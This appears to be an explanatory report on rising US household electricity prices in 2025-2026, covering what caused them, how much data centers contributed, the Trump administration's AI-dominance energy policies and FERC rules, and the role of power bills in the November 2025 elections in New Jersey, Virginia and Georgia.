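The 18% figure is the most misleading. Reason and many others compared the average price in January 2025, 15.94 cents per kWh, with the average in April 2026, 18.83 cents. But the EIA's average is usually lower in winter than in spring. For example, a household that pays a fixed charge of $20 a month plus 15 cents per kWh would pay an average of 17 cents per kWh if it used 1,000 kWh in a cold January, and 18.3 cents if it used 600 kWh in a mild April. Its average price would rise by almost 8% with no change in the utility's rates.

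The national data follow this seasonal pattern. YCharts' *US Electric Utility Residential Retail Price* (2025) shows that the price rose by 5.6% between January and March 2022, fell by 4.6% between September and December 2025, and rose by 7.9% between January and April 2026. The 18% increase combines a rise of 10.1% between January and April 2025, much of it seasonal, with a rise of 7.3% over the following year. The 7.3% figure compares April with April, so it avoids the seasonal variation.

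Trump's critics did not need the larger number, since 7.3% was still about twice the rate of inflation. But the same flaw affects the 13% increase "since the start of 2025" in the Senate Democrats' report and the 16% increase to May 2026 in *An Affordability Crisis of Trump's Own Making* (2026), a report by the environmental group NRDC.

A household's electricity bill depends on how much it uses as well as on the price. In November 2025 the Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Annual Electricity Bills Are Up $100 Per Family Under President Trump* (2025) projected that the average household would pay about $100 more that year than in 2024, with increases in 47 states. In March 2026 the same Democratic staff raised the figure to $110, or 6.4%. Comparing full years removes seasonal effects but not differences in weather. August 2026, for example, was hotter than the previous August in 45 states.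 Households bought 7.9% more electricity at a 3.4% higher price, so they spent nearly 12% more.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, put the average monthly utility bill at $280 in early 2026, up 12% since the end of 2024. The $280 figure is almost twice the average electricity bill because it covers other utilities.

### Gas, wires and bad weather

Natural gas prices explain much of the timing, because gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity. Gas prices rose in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, were unusually low in 2024 and rose again in 2025. Household electricity prices followed roughly the same course. Helen Kou, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, told GBH that gas clearly drove the increases in 2025. Wholesale electricity prices had risen by more than 60% in New York and New England and by 45% in the mid-Atlantic states.

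Household electricity prices reflect only part of such a swing. Utility Dive reported that in November 2025 the benchmark price of gas was 88.5% higher than a year earlier, while the average household price of electricity was 5.5% higher. Fuel is one part of the bill, and many utilities buy it under long contracts or pass on changes with a delay.

Network costs change more slowly and seldom fall. Once a commission has approved a new line, customers pay for it over decades. Much American equipment is old, and utilities have been replacing it while transformers and other parts have become expensive. SAN's *Surging energy prices drive inflation to 3%* cites an analysis that found that capital costs rose 35% after inflation as utilities replaced equipment and protected their systems against extreme weather. Brendan Pierpont of the think tank Energy Innovation told the Washington Examiner that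 old power plants are also getting more expensive to run. The average cost of a coal plant rose 28% between 2021 and 2024.

Utilities asked state regulators for $9.2 billion in rate increases in the second quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. In May, the EIA expected household electricity prices in parts of the East Coast to rise by as much as 7% a year for two years. Utilities there blamed fuel, growing demand and the need to strengthen the grid against storms, according to Facilities Dive.

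Wildfires have affected prices most in the West. California utilities have spent billions of dollars on burying lines, clearing trees and paying for fires that their equipment started. The average summer price in California, Oregon and Washington rose from 19.1 cents in 2021 to 26.1 cents in 2024, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). That 36% increase was well above the national one. The price then stopped rising, and the EIA forecast 26.3 cents for summer 2026. The large increase in these states therefore came under Biden, while the sharpest increases under Trump were in the East.

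Liang Min, who directs a Stanford University program on the power grid, expected the spending on wires to continue in any case. "Bills would go up even without data centers," Min told Plautz in *Trump wants data centers to pay for power* (2026).

### How much did data centers add?

Electricity demand grew by only 0.2% a year between 2010 and 2019, then by 1.1% a year between 2019 and 2025, including 2.1% in 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that EUCI cites. Data centers are a leading reason for the faster growth, along with new factories, electric vehicles and heat pumps.

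Data centers cannot have been the main cause of the increase under Biden, because three-quarters of it came in the two years to January 2023, when the AI building boom had barely begun.

The most thorough study of the question is by researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. They compared price changes across states after 2019 and looked for what the states with large increases had in common. Nationally, prices had roughly kept pace with inflation up to 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in states where demand grew. Plautz reports that the researchers attributed higher costs mainly to spending on the grid, recovery from natural disasters and the changing price of gas, rather than to serving data centers.

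North Dakota is their most striking case. Demand there grew by almost 40% between 2019 and 2024, partly because of new data centers, while the average price fell by about 3 cents per kWh after inflation. In August 2026 the state still had the lowest average price in the country, at 8.91 cents per kWh across all customers. It produces more wind and coal power than it can use, and lines to other states are often full, so a data center there can buy electricity that would otherwise have had few buyers.

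Some later figures fit the same pattern. Utah and New Mexico had the fastest growth in electricity sales in the year to August 2026, at more than 13% each, and were among only four states where the average price fell. The pattern had therefore not disappeared, though one hot month proves little by itself.

There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. Developers look for places with cheap and plentiful power, so low prices may attract data centers instead of resulting from them. The average price can also fall without anyone paying less. Suppose a state's customers buy 10 million megawatt-hours at 12 cents per kWh, and a data center then buys 4 million at an industrial rate of 6 cents. The state's average price drops to 10.3 cents, although every household pays what it paid before. Plautz notes that households in the states with growing demand did not necessarily see lower costs.

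Bloomberg found a more worrying pattern in wholesale prices. It compared 2025 prices at thousands of points on the grid with those of five years earlier. In some areas near data centers, prices had risen by as much as 267%. More than 70% of the points where prices rose were within 50 miles of significant data center activity.

These numbers are weaker evidence against data centers than they seem. Wholesale prices were very low in 2020 because of the pandemic and cheap gas, so almost any later year looks expensive by comparison. A circle with a 50-mile radius is larger than Connecticut, and data centers tend to be near big cities, where the grid is most congested and has many of its pricing points. It is hard to tell how much data centers contributed to the increases without knowing how many of the points where prices did not rise were also within 50 miles of one. The analysis is therefore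 better evidence that data centers and high wholesale prices occur in the same places than that one causes the other. Wholesale prices also do not pass directly into household bills.

The Harvard study by Martin and Peskoe shows how utilities can move a data center's costs onto other customers, but it does not estimate how much this has added to the average bill. It is compatible with the Berkeley findings, because households can subsidize a data center even in a state where the average price is falling. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, rejects the view that data centers are driving up other customers' bills. Its members know in detail what data centers cost to serve, but they also earn a return on what they build for them.

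Much of the disagreement arises from looking at different periods and places. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and in the Berkeley comparison its demand grew by about 14% between 2019 and 2024 while its average price fell by about 1 cent after inflation. But by February 2026, the price there was 26.3% higher than a year before. A cold winter, expensive gas and the rising cost of securing enough power plants for PJM's growing demand all contributed. A study that ends in 2024 mostly covers a period when the grid had spare capacity, which was running out in PJM. Gas and wires still contributed more to the national average price in 2025 than data centers did. Data centers are a much more plausible cause of higher prices for households in Virginia or Ohio in 2026.

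### State policy

The Berkeley researchers found that prices rose more in states that required utilities to buy renewable power and where that power was relatively costly. Prices also rose more where many households had rooftop solar panels and received generous credit for their surplus power. Those households buy less from the grid and pay less toward its fixed costs, so other customers pay more. Wind and solar plants built without purchase requirements did not have the same effect.

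Conservatives have emphasized that electricity costs more in Democratic states. A Newsday opinion piece cited a claim by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, that 86% of the states with above-average prices vote Democratic. Eight of the ten states with the cheapest electricity are reliably Republican. The same piece put California's price at more than double the national average. In August 2026 it was just under double, at 29.0 cents per kilowatt-hour for all customers, compared with 14.9 cents nationally.

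This is a fair point about price levels, and the findings on renewable requirements and rooftop solar partly support it. But it does less to explain why prices rose after January 2025. Trump won Ohio and Pennsylvania in 2024, and both had among the steepest increases in the year to February 2026. In August, Georgia, which he also won, had the largest increase on the mainland, at 17.3%.

### What the war with Iran did

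The war that began days after the speech sharply raised the price of oil, which at one point reached almost $120 a barrel. Gasoline prices were affected most, and in October 2026 they were 37.4% higher than a year earlier. General inflation rose from 2.4% in January to 3.8% in April and was 3.7% in September, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026). Trump could no longer point to cheap gasoline to offset expensive electricity, as he had in February.

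Electricity was affected far less, because American power plants burn very little oil. Hawaii is the main exception, and its average electricity price was 25.6% higher in August 2026 than a year before, the largest increase of any state. Natural gas matters much more on the mainland, and its price did not follow that of oil. In February, before the war, the EIA expected gas to average $4.31 per million British thermal units in 2026. By May it had cut that forecast to $3.50, even though it expected the world's oil stocks to shrink much faster than it had forecast in April. One likely reason is that American gas export terminals were already busy, so higher prices overseas could not increase exports much.

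The Senate Democrats' report overstates the rise in gasoline prices. It describes an increase from about $2.30 to $3.60 a gallon in the first days of the war, but $2.30 is the low figure Trump had used in his speech. The national average at the time was $2.94.

### The dispute over blame

Trump and his officials blame Biden for retiring coal and gas plants too quickly and favoring wind and solar. Steve Milloy, who served on Trump's first transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency, told the Washington Examiner that prices had been rising for some time "because of all the green stuff." Milloy argued that utilities prefer new wind and solar farms to old coal plants because they earn a return only on the new farms. But he did not expect prices to fall under Trump and hoped only that they would rise more slowly.

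This argument has some merit. The closure of coal and gas plants coincided with the growth of data centers and left some regions with little spare generating capacity. But electricity prices rose most under Biden in years when gas was expensive, and having more gas plants would not have protected the grid from that. New onshore wind is also often cheaper than new gas power, at $37 to $86 per megawatt-hour before subsidies compared with $48 to $109, according to figures from the investment bank Lazard cited by Senate Democrats. Milloy's side of the argument is stronger on the backup plants and long power lines that wind can require, which those figures leave out.

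Democrats blame Trump mainly for equipment tariffs, gas exports, and hostility to wind and solar power. They also say he promoted data centers while holding back the power plants that could have supplied them most quickly.

The tariffs have probably raised utilities' costs. The United States imports most of its transformers, and utilities were already waiting more than two years for large ones. The Supreme Court struck down some of the tariffs in 2026, but Reason reports that a 15% tariff on some grid equipment remained. Utilities recover the price of a transformer over many years, so most of that cost has yet to reach households.

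Gas exports better explain the 2025 increase, because gas was its main cause and selling more abroad leaves less at home. Trump supports exports and has pressed other countries to buy more. But export terminals take years to build, and those that raised shipments in 2025 were under construction before he returned to office.

The administration blocked wind and solar projects and ordered some old coal plants to stay open. The coal orders immediately raised costs for some customers. The July 2025 budget law, which ended tax credits for wind and solar early, affects prices much more slowly. According to the Senate Democrats, it raised the cost of projects planned for 2028 to 2030 and could add up to 18% to electricity rates over a decade. James Coleman of the conservative American Enterprise Institute similarly told GBH that barriers to new energy investment and uncertainty about it push prices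 up.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has gone further than most of the industry in defending data centers. In July 2026 he called them "the greatest tool we have right now to stop the rise of electricity prices," Common Dreams reported. The Berkeley results partly support his claim for regions with spare power plants and lines. Other regions need to build more first, and the administration has held up many of the wind and solar projects that could have opened soonest.

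## The drive for AI dominance and its need for power

Trump wanted data centers built faster, although slower construction would have eased the pressure on electricity prices. His administration sees AI as a race against China and a shortage of electricity as one of the main obstacles to winning it. By the time he announced the pledge, he had spent 13 months trying to remove that obstacle, mostly by loosening federal rules.

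### What dominance means

The administration explained its aim of AI dominance in *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies published in July 2025. In the plan, dominance means having the most powerful AI systems, finding uses for them that other countries want to copy, and getting the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright added a military reason when the companies signed the pledge on March 4, 2026. He said the country that leads in AI "will be the military superpower," according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026).

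Developers train and run AI systems on huge numbers of chips, which draw power day and night. America's AI Action Plan said that American energy capacity had "stagnated since the 1970s" while China rapidly built out its grid, and that AI dominance depended on changing this. That was an exaggeration, since American power plants produce more than twice as much electricity as they did in 1975. But demand barely grew in the 2010s, so the industry had little recent practice in building quickly.

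Trump went further at the signing and said that energy demand would more than triple by 2035. To triple in a decade, electricity demand would have to grow nearly 12% a year, compared with 2.1% in 2025.

### The energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14156* (2025), he called the country's energy supply inadequate and warned that the problem would soon get much worse because of the power needed for "the next generation of technology," though he did not mention AI by name. He also blamed Biden's policies for high energy prices, so the order combined the two concerns that the pledge would later address. During the campaign, he had promised to declare an emergency over rising energy costs, according to E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense*.

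The order directed agencies to use any emergency powers available to them to speed up drilling, pipelines and power plants. The Army Corps of Engineers was to use its emergency procedures for permits to build in wetlands and rivers. A committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act was to meet at least every three months. These measures could shorten the wait for a permit, but they had no direct effect on what utilities charge.

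The order's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower. It leaves out wind and solar, so the emergency did not help them.

### The Action Plan and the permit order

In the Action Plan's chapter on the grid, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration first wanted to keep existing power plants from closing too early and to use idle backup generators when demand peaks. It also wanted to get more electricity through existing lines and to find ways for large customers to manage their use at critical times. Among new plants, it gave priority to "reliable, dispatchable" ones, which operators can turn on when needed. It also proposed changing power markets to reward investment in the plants the grid needs. Utility Dive noted that these proposals were in line with the administration's earlier efforts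 to delay the closure of coal plants.

The chapter promises "affordable" power for all Americans but does not address how to divide the cost of new plants and power lines between data centers and other ratepayers. The pledge addressed that question seven months later.

On July 23, 2025, the day he released the plan, Trump signed *Executive Order 14318* (2025), on permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts (MW). Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve or fund, which can take years. The order calls for agencies to exempt types of data center work that normally do little harm. Under the order, federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost is also presumed not to trigger a study. Developers could seek loans, grants and tax incentives, and build on federal land, including military bases. The same help is available for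 transmission lines and for equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but the order does not list wind or solar.

These changes were slower and narrower than they sounded. Many require agencies to rewrite regulations, a long process that is likely to bring lawsuits, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*. Paige Lambermont of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute supported easier permits but warned that "only so much of this can be done by executive power alone." Her *Trump’s AI action plan calls for dispatchable resources and grid upgrades* called for major changes to the underlying environmental laws, which only Congress can make. A data center on private land may need few federal permits anyway.

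The order revoked one that Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Biden's order offered federal sites to AI developers who would bring enough new clean power to match their needs and pay the full cost, so that other customers' bills would not rise. Trump's pledge later revived much of that bargain without requiring clean power.

### Faster connections to the grid

A data center with all its permits may still wait years for a grid connection. The utility or grid operator first has to study whether its lines can carry the extra power and what it must upgrade. On October 23, 2025, Wright asked FERC to standardize and speed up these studies. He called the matter an "urgent issue" and set a deadline of April 30, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Unleash American Industry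 and Innovation* (2025) presented the request as a way for the country to lead in AI.

Wright's proposal covered customers that need more than 20 MW. Those that agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power could have their studies done sooner, perhaps within 60 days. They might also have to pay for all the upgrades their connection required, but FERC asked for comments on whether they should get this money back over time. If a data center pays $50 million for a new line and the utility credits that sum to its bills over ten years, the data center has only lent the money, and the utility has to recover it from its customers in general, including households.

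FERC's commissioners attended the pledge signing in March. Trump asked them to stand, called them "the most powerful people in the country" and said, "Please get us those approvals." This was unusually direct pressure on a commission that is supposed to act independently.

On June 18, FERC gave each of the six regional grid operators 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose better ones, instead of writing the national rule Wright had asked for. FERC wanted them to address the speed of studies, cost shifts, on-site generation, customers who can cut their use, and joint studies of data centers and the plants that serve them. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any tariff by themselves. They also did not apply in areas without a regional operator, such as much of the Southeast,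 though the law firm White & Case notes that FERC left Wright's proposal open there.

Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC did less than the administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash." FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the status quo in much of the country "not good enough," and the commission thought operators could finish studies of large loads in 60 to 90 days, according to the National Law Review. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act, Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). Mark Christie, a Republican former chairman, preferred the separate orders to Wright's "very flawed regulation," according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center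 Orders*.

Wright and his deputy, James Danly, said the orders would help fulfill the pledge. Danly credited the orders with preventing unfair cost shifts onto existing customers (Department of Energy, 2026). But FERC explicitly left it to the states to address cost shifts among retail customers, such as those from a data center to its neighbors.

The limits of FERC's authority then became clearer. PJM had proposed to curtail power to large customers that did not bring new generation to match their demand, which would have made much of Trump's promise a condition of service. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

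The operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM proposed a one-year review that would study large loads and new power plants together, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had considered for loads alone, but a joint review could show whether enough generation will be ready when a data center opens. The new rules were still proposals more than a year after Wright's request.

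### Where the own-power idea came from

Trump told the companies at the signing that it was "sort of my idea" for them to build their own plants. He said he had suggested it to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who could not believe the government would allow it. One company submitted plans without a power plant because it thought he had been joking.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Trump had been talking about the issue since the campaign and had made it a focus of his speech when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, recalled that in one of their first meetings Trump had wanted to "make our AI companies into energy companies."

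All three accounts come from a ceremony where speakers competed to praise the president, but earlier evidence supports them. Three days after his inauguration, Trump told the World Economic Forum by video that companies could build power plants beside their data centers instead of relying on an old grid. The idea is much less prominent in the written policy. The Action Plan's closest provisions offer federal land for plants that serve data centers and faster reviews for data center energy projects. Trump can fairly claim to have promoted the idea early in his term, but he did not invent it. Factories have generated their own power for more than a century, and Biden's order had already asked AI developers to bring new supply.

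### What the companies gain

The main benefit for the companies is speed. Trump said the choice "really was not about cost," because nobody could double the capacity of the old grid within months or years. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told him that the next three years were in many ways "the whole game."

Delay is expensive for companies that spend on this scale. Trump mentioned data centers that cost $60 billion. If one sat finished but without power for a year, the interest alone would be $3 billion at a 5% rate. Its owner could therefore save money by paying much more than the market price for electricity that arrived sooner.

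A data center with its own plant can also need less from the grid. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centers located beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that such a data center can reserve only the power it expects to take from the grid. A 500 MW data center with a 450 MW plant might reserve 50 MW, and PJM would plan for and secure only that amount. The data center could then avoid costly network upgrades and years of delay. If its plant failed, it would have to cut its use or pay a penalty.

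FERC was stricter about existing plants. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an owner that wants to divert a plant's output from the grid to a data center must first wait for any upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable, and pay for them. These requirements address reliability, but other customers still lose a source of power.

Companies also hoped the pledge would make them more welcome. Trump told them they "need some PR help" and said communities had rejected some data centers because they feared higher bills.

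His promise of quick permits was less useful. He said the government now approved gas plants in about two weeks and nuclear plants in about three weeks. But developers expected a new gas plant to take at least five years because of supply chain backlogs, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. A faster permit doesn't shorten the wait for a turbine. Smaller gas engines can arrive sooner, but they usually burn more fuel for each unit of electricity.

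### Can the country have both?

At the signing, Wright recalled that Trump had told him in his first week as secretary that America had to lead in AI, and that he should get bureaucracy out of the way and treat businesses as partners. Wright did not list electricity prices among these instructions, but a few minutes later he said Trump had recognized "from the start" that the country had to lead in AI and also stop the rise in electricity prices, and that these aims were "not in contradiction." He reasoned that the companies were rich and capable enough to build the power themselves. He pointed to states where utilities working with them had announced multiyear rate freezes, and to Indiana, where one such utility had filed to lower its rates.

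Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who was running to keep his seat, said people in Ohio wanted to beat China and liked the construction jobs, but were "worried about their energy prices." In his view, the pledge solved that problem. Sacks described the alternative as Senator Bernie Sanders's approach, which he said was to ban data centers and stop the economic growth they brought. Most of the pledge's critics wanted something between the pledge and a ban, such as binding rules on who pays.

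Wright is correct that the two aims can be compatible, since a data center can lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare capacity. Whether this happens across a whole region depends largely on timing, because a data center usually takes less time to build than a large power plant.

A region with a peak demand of 100 gigawatts (GW) and 115 GW of power plants has a reserve of 15%. If data centers add 3 GW a year to the peak and no new plants open until after the third year, demand reaches 109 GW and the reserve shrinks to about 5.5%. Energy and capacity prices rise well before that point, even if every data center company has promised to pay for new generation. To keep the 15% reserve, the region would need more than 10 GW of new plants within those three years.

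A faster remedy is for data centers to cut their use by 9 GW during the few hours when demand peaks, which would keep the reserve at 15% without any new plants. Google's president, Ruth Porat, said at the signing that the company already shifted computing work during extreme weather. Data centers can also draw less from the grid by running backup generators. Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, described data centers near Reno that had run theirs when California was short of power. Wright's proposal to FERC rewarded this kind of flexibility, which makes it more helpful to households than a rule that only sped up connections.

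Demand had already outrun supply in PJM, which fell short of its reserve target in 2026 as data centers multiplied (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW, but utilities then cut their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Customers can therefore end up paying for unneeded plants if planners trust inflated forecasts, but planners who discount the forecasts risk a shortage.

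### Wind, coal and clean energy credits

If the danger is that power will arrive too late, the country needs whichever sources can provide it soonest. The administration and its critics disagree about which sources those are.

Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, told E&E News that officials talked about abundant energy while "creating scarcity," and asked where they would get the power. Developers can often build wind and solar farms faster than large gas plants, and the nuclear and advanced geothermal plants that the administration favors are years away. Yet Trump called wind worthless at the signing and told the companies, "you don't get approvals for wind."

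Trump also said that China makes wind turbines for others but has no wind farms of its own. In fact, China has more wind power than any other country, and wind and solar made up most of the generating capacity it added in 2024. The Action Plan had described China's expanding grid as the challenge America had to meet.

The early end of tax credits for wind and solar also discourages new supply. Without the credits, utilities pay more for new projects or developers build fewer, which leaves the grid more dependent on gas. An 18% increase in electricity rates over a decade, the upper end of the Senate Democrats' estimate, would add about $26 a month to the average 2024 household bill. The estimate comes from Trump's opponents and does not count what taxpayers save. The White House describes the credits as "massive taxpayer subsidies for unreliable energy sources," and households that pay more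 for electricity may also contribute less to those subsidies through their taxes.

The administration's best argument is about reliability. Data centers run around the clock, but a wind farm produces little on a still evening, however cheap its power is on average. Batteries can cover a few hours but not a week of calm winter weather. A grid that relies heavily on wind and solar needs other plants in reserve, and somebody has to pay for them. Gas plants can also fail in bad weather, as many did in Texas during the freeze of February 2021.

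The White House says that Trump saved 74 coal plants from regulations that would have closed them. It also credits him with keeping 17,000 MW of power plants running, enough for 12.75 million homes. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per home, slightly more than an average household uses, so the plants would have to run at close to full power all year to supply that many. Coal plants typically run at about half of full power. The 17,000 MW figure is more meaningful as a measure of the power available at peak times.

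The White House says these plants reduce costs for consumers but does not estimate by how much, so there is no figure to compare with the Democrats' 18%. The orders to keep coal plants open have raised costs for some customers, but an old plant can still be worth the money in a region short of reserves because it is available immediately.

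## The November 2025 elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia

Democrats won three campaigns in which they had talked often about electricity bills on November 4, 2025, twelve days after Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to speed up grid connections for data centers. Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey, Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's, and two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that regulates Georgia's largest utility. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*, called opposition to rising power prices "a key factor" in all three states. The evidence for this is stronger in Georgia than in New Jersey or Virginia.

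The New Jersey percentages below come from Akashic's *New Jersey 2025 Governor Election*, and the Georgia percentages are calculated from the vote counts in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025).

| Race | Democrat | Republican | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey governor | Mikie Sherrill, 56.8% | Jack Ciattarelli, 42.5% | 14.3 points |
| Virginia governor | Abigail Spanberger, 57.6% | Winsome Earle-Sears, 42.2% | 15.4 points |
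| Georgia commission, District 2 | Alicia Johnson, 62.7% | Tim Echols, 37.3% | 25.5 points |
| Georgia commission, District 3 | Peter Hubbard, 62.9% | Fitz Johnson, 37.1% | 25.9 points |

### New Jersey and the rate freeze

In February 2025 New Jersey's utility commission, the Board of Public Utilities, announced that the average household bill would rise by 17% to 20% on June 1, depending on the utility. A household using 650 kWh a month from PSE&G, the state's largest utility, would pay $182.71 instead of $155.84. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2025) attributed the increase mainly to the capacity price in PJM, which forecasts of data center demand had helped to push up. The Board could do little about the increase, because New Jersey's utilities buy power for households at a yearly auction and the Board can only certify the result. Each auction fixes the price of a third of the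 supply for three years, so the expensive 2025 purchase stays in bills until May 2028.

Sherrill, then a member of Congress, released a plan that August. She promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs on her first day as governor and to freeze rates. She also wanted to build more clean power. She spent more than $16 million, a quarter of her advertising budget, on messages about energy costs, according to *Sherrill Wins Gubernatorial Election After Holding Republicans Accountable for Skyrocketing Energy Costs* (2025), from the advocacy group Climate Power.

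Her opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, had just as much reason to talk about bills, because a Democrat, Phil Murphy, had governed the state for almost eight years. Emerson College Polling's *Jersey Voters Blame Governor, Utility Companies for Utility Costs* (2025), a survey from late September, suggested blaming Murphy could work. Ciattarelli wanted to leave the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), in which ten states make fossil fuel plants buy permits for their carbon emissions. He said leaving would save ratepayers half a billion dollars a year. He also promised to ban offshore wind and to add gas and nuclear power, PhillyVoice reported.

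The permits do raise prices. PhillyVoice's *Jack Ciattarelli pledges to pull New Jersey from greenhouse gas initiative* (2025) explains that gas plants in New Jersey add the cost of permits to their offers, so PJM sometimes runs a coal plant in a state that doesn't require permits instead. Richard Tabors, a consultant who thought the program no longer worked in New Jersey, estimated the net extra cost in 2025 at $436 million for New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware together, so Ciattarelli's figure looks too high for one state. If it left the program, New Jersey would also have lost its income from selling permits, as much as $275 million in 2024, some of which was going toward credits on household bills. Ciattarelli's campaign replied that the state could find the money elsewhere in its budget.

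Sherrill signed her first executive order at her inauguration on January 20, 2026. She called it a freeze, but the text, reproduced in full in *What Gov. Mikie Sherrill’s first executive order does* (Knapp, 2026), is more modest. It orders the Board to give households credits that offset any increase in the cost of electricity supply during 2026. It asks the Board only to "consider" pausing, "to the extent permitted by law," utilities' requests to raise delivery charges, which the Board does control.

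Supply makes up about half of a typical electricity bill in New Jersey, as the energy consultant Abe Silverman explained in WHYY's *N.J. Gov. Sherrill wants to freeze rate hikes*. The state could hold that half steady only by covering any increase itself. It had funded earlier credits with permit income and a surcharge that customers paid on their electricity bills, and the order directed the Board to use the same or similar sources.

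After the February 2026 auction, the Board expected typical customers' monthly bills to fall by $3.23 at PSE&G and $1.17 at Rockland, and to rise by $0.22 at Atlantic City Electric and $2.23 at JCP&L. The Board's president credited a cap on PJM's capacity price that Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had negotiated, according to WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*. Sherrill's order therefore had to cancel only the small increases at Atlantic City Electric and JCP&L, and it left the much larger 2025 increase in place. The state also took $25 off August bills, slightly less than the 2025 increase added to a typical PSE&G customer's bill each month.

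Sherrill has since signed a law that creates a separate ratepayer class for data centers. She expects her measures to save customers a total of a billion dollars a year once they take effect. But *NJ Gov. Sherrill warns utilities to keep rates stable* (Warren, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, she stopped short of promising a second freeze. JCP&L had already proposed raising rates by roughly 8% starting in 2028 to pay for storm repairs and better equipment. Sherrill said she found the need for repairs compelling but was skeptical of utilities' argument that they must also earn a decent return for investors.

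### Virginia and the data centers' share

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, according to the news site Trellis. Spanberger, a former member of Congress, wanted data center owners to pay a "fair share" of the cost of the grid equipment their facilities need. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks before the vote that her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Winsome Earle-Sears, supported continued data center growth and blamed the state's Democratic leaders for its energy problems.

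Spanberger did not define a fair share, and Virginia Mercury's *With Democrats in charge in Virginia, Spanberger targets lower energy bills* (2025) noted that she had given few specifics. Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, had a more specific proposal before regulators, which would put data centers and other very large customers in their own rate class, with 14-year contracts and take-or-pay terms. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts would pay for at least 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation, however little it used. Regulators had not ruled on the proposal by election day.

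Spanberger also promised to produce more power in Virginia and to rejoin RGGI, the carbon program that Ciattarelli wanted New Jersey to leave. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, had withdrawn the state from the program and called it an unnecessary tax. The program had cost Dominion's customers a little over $2 per bill, and the state had spent the money on energy efficiency and flood protection.

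Spanberger's win gave Democrats full control of the state government, and they added 13 seats to their majority in the House of Delegates. In their 2026 budget, they created a tax on the electricity data centers use. The governor's office presents the tax as her way of making data centers pay their share. The revenue goes to the state, though, so the tax lowers other customers' bills only if the state spends the money on that. Spanberger rejected data center bans, which she described as "walking away from the table," and defended the industry's importance to the economy and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026).

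### Georgia's utility regulators

Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission statewide. They have the final say over how Georgia Power generates electricity and what it charges its 2.3 million customers. Customers who are angry about their bills can therefore vote against the commissioners who approved the rates, unlike customers in New Jersey, where utility regulators are not elected.

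The all-Republican commission had approved six increases in about three years. These cost customers an average of $516 more a year, according to Skibell (2026), in *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections*, and a typical household bill had passed $175 a month. Amy (2025), in *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans out*, attributes the increases to natural gas prices and construction, including two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle. The plant cost $35 billion, nearly twice its original budget, and a pledge by technology companies could not have changed that. Skibell also cites forecasts of growing demand, partly from data centers.

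The Democratic candidates were Alicia Johnson, a health care consultant, and Peter Hubbard, a clean energy advocate. Hubbard later summarized their message as why bills were high, followed by "here's the solution, which is to vote for me." Environmental groups spent more than $3 million on the race. They first had to explain what the commission was, so they mailed pamphlets, visited apartment complexes and hired comedians to make videos. They also drove customers to a commission meeting in a bus with the slogan "power bills too high."

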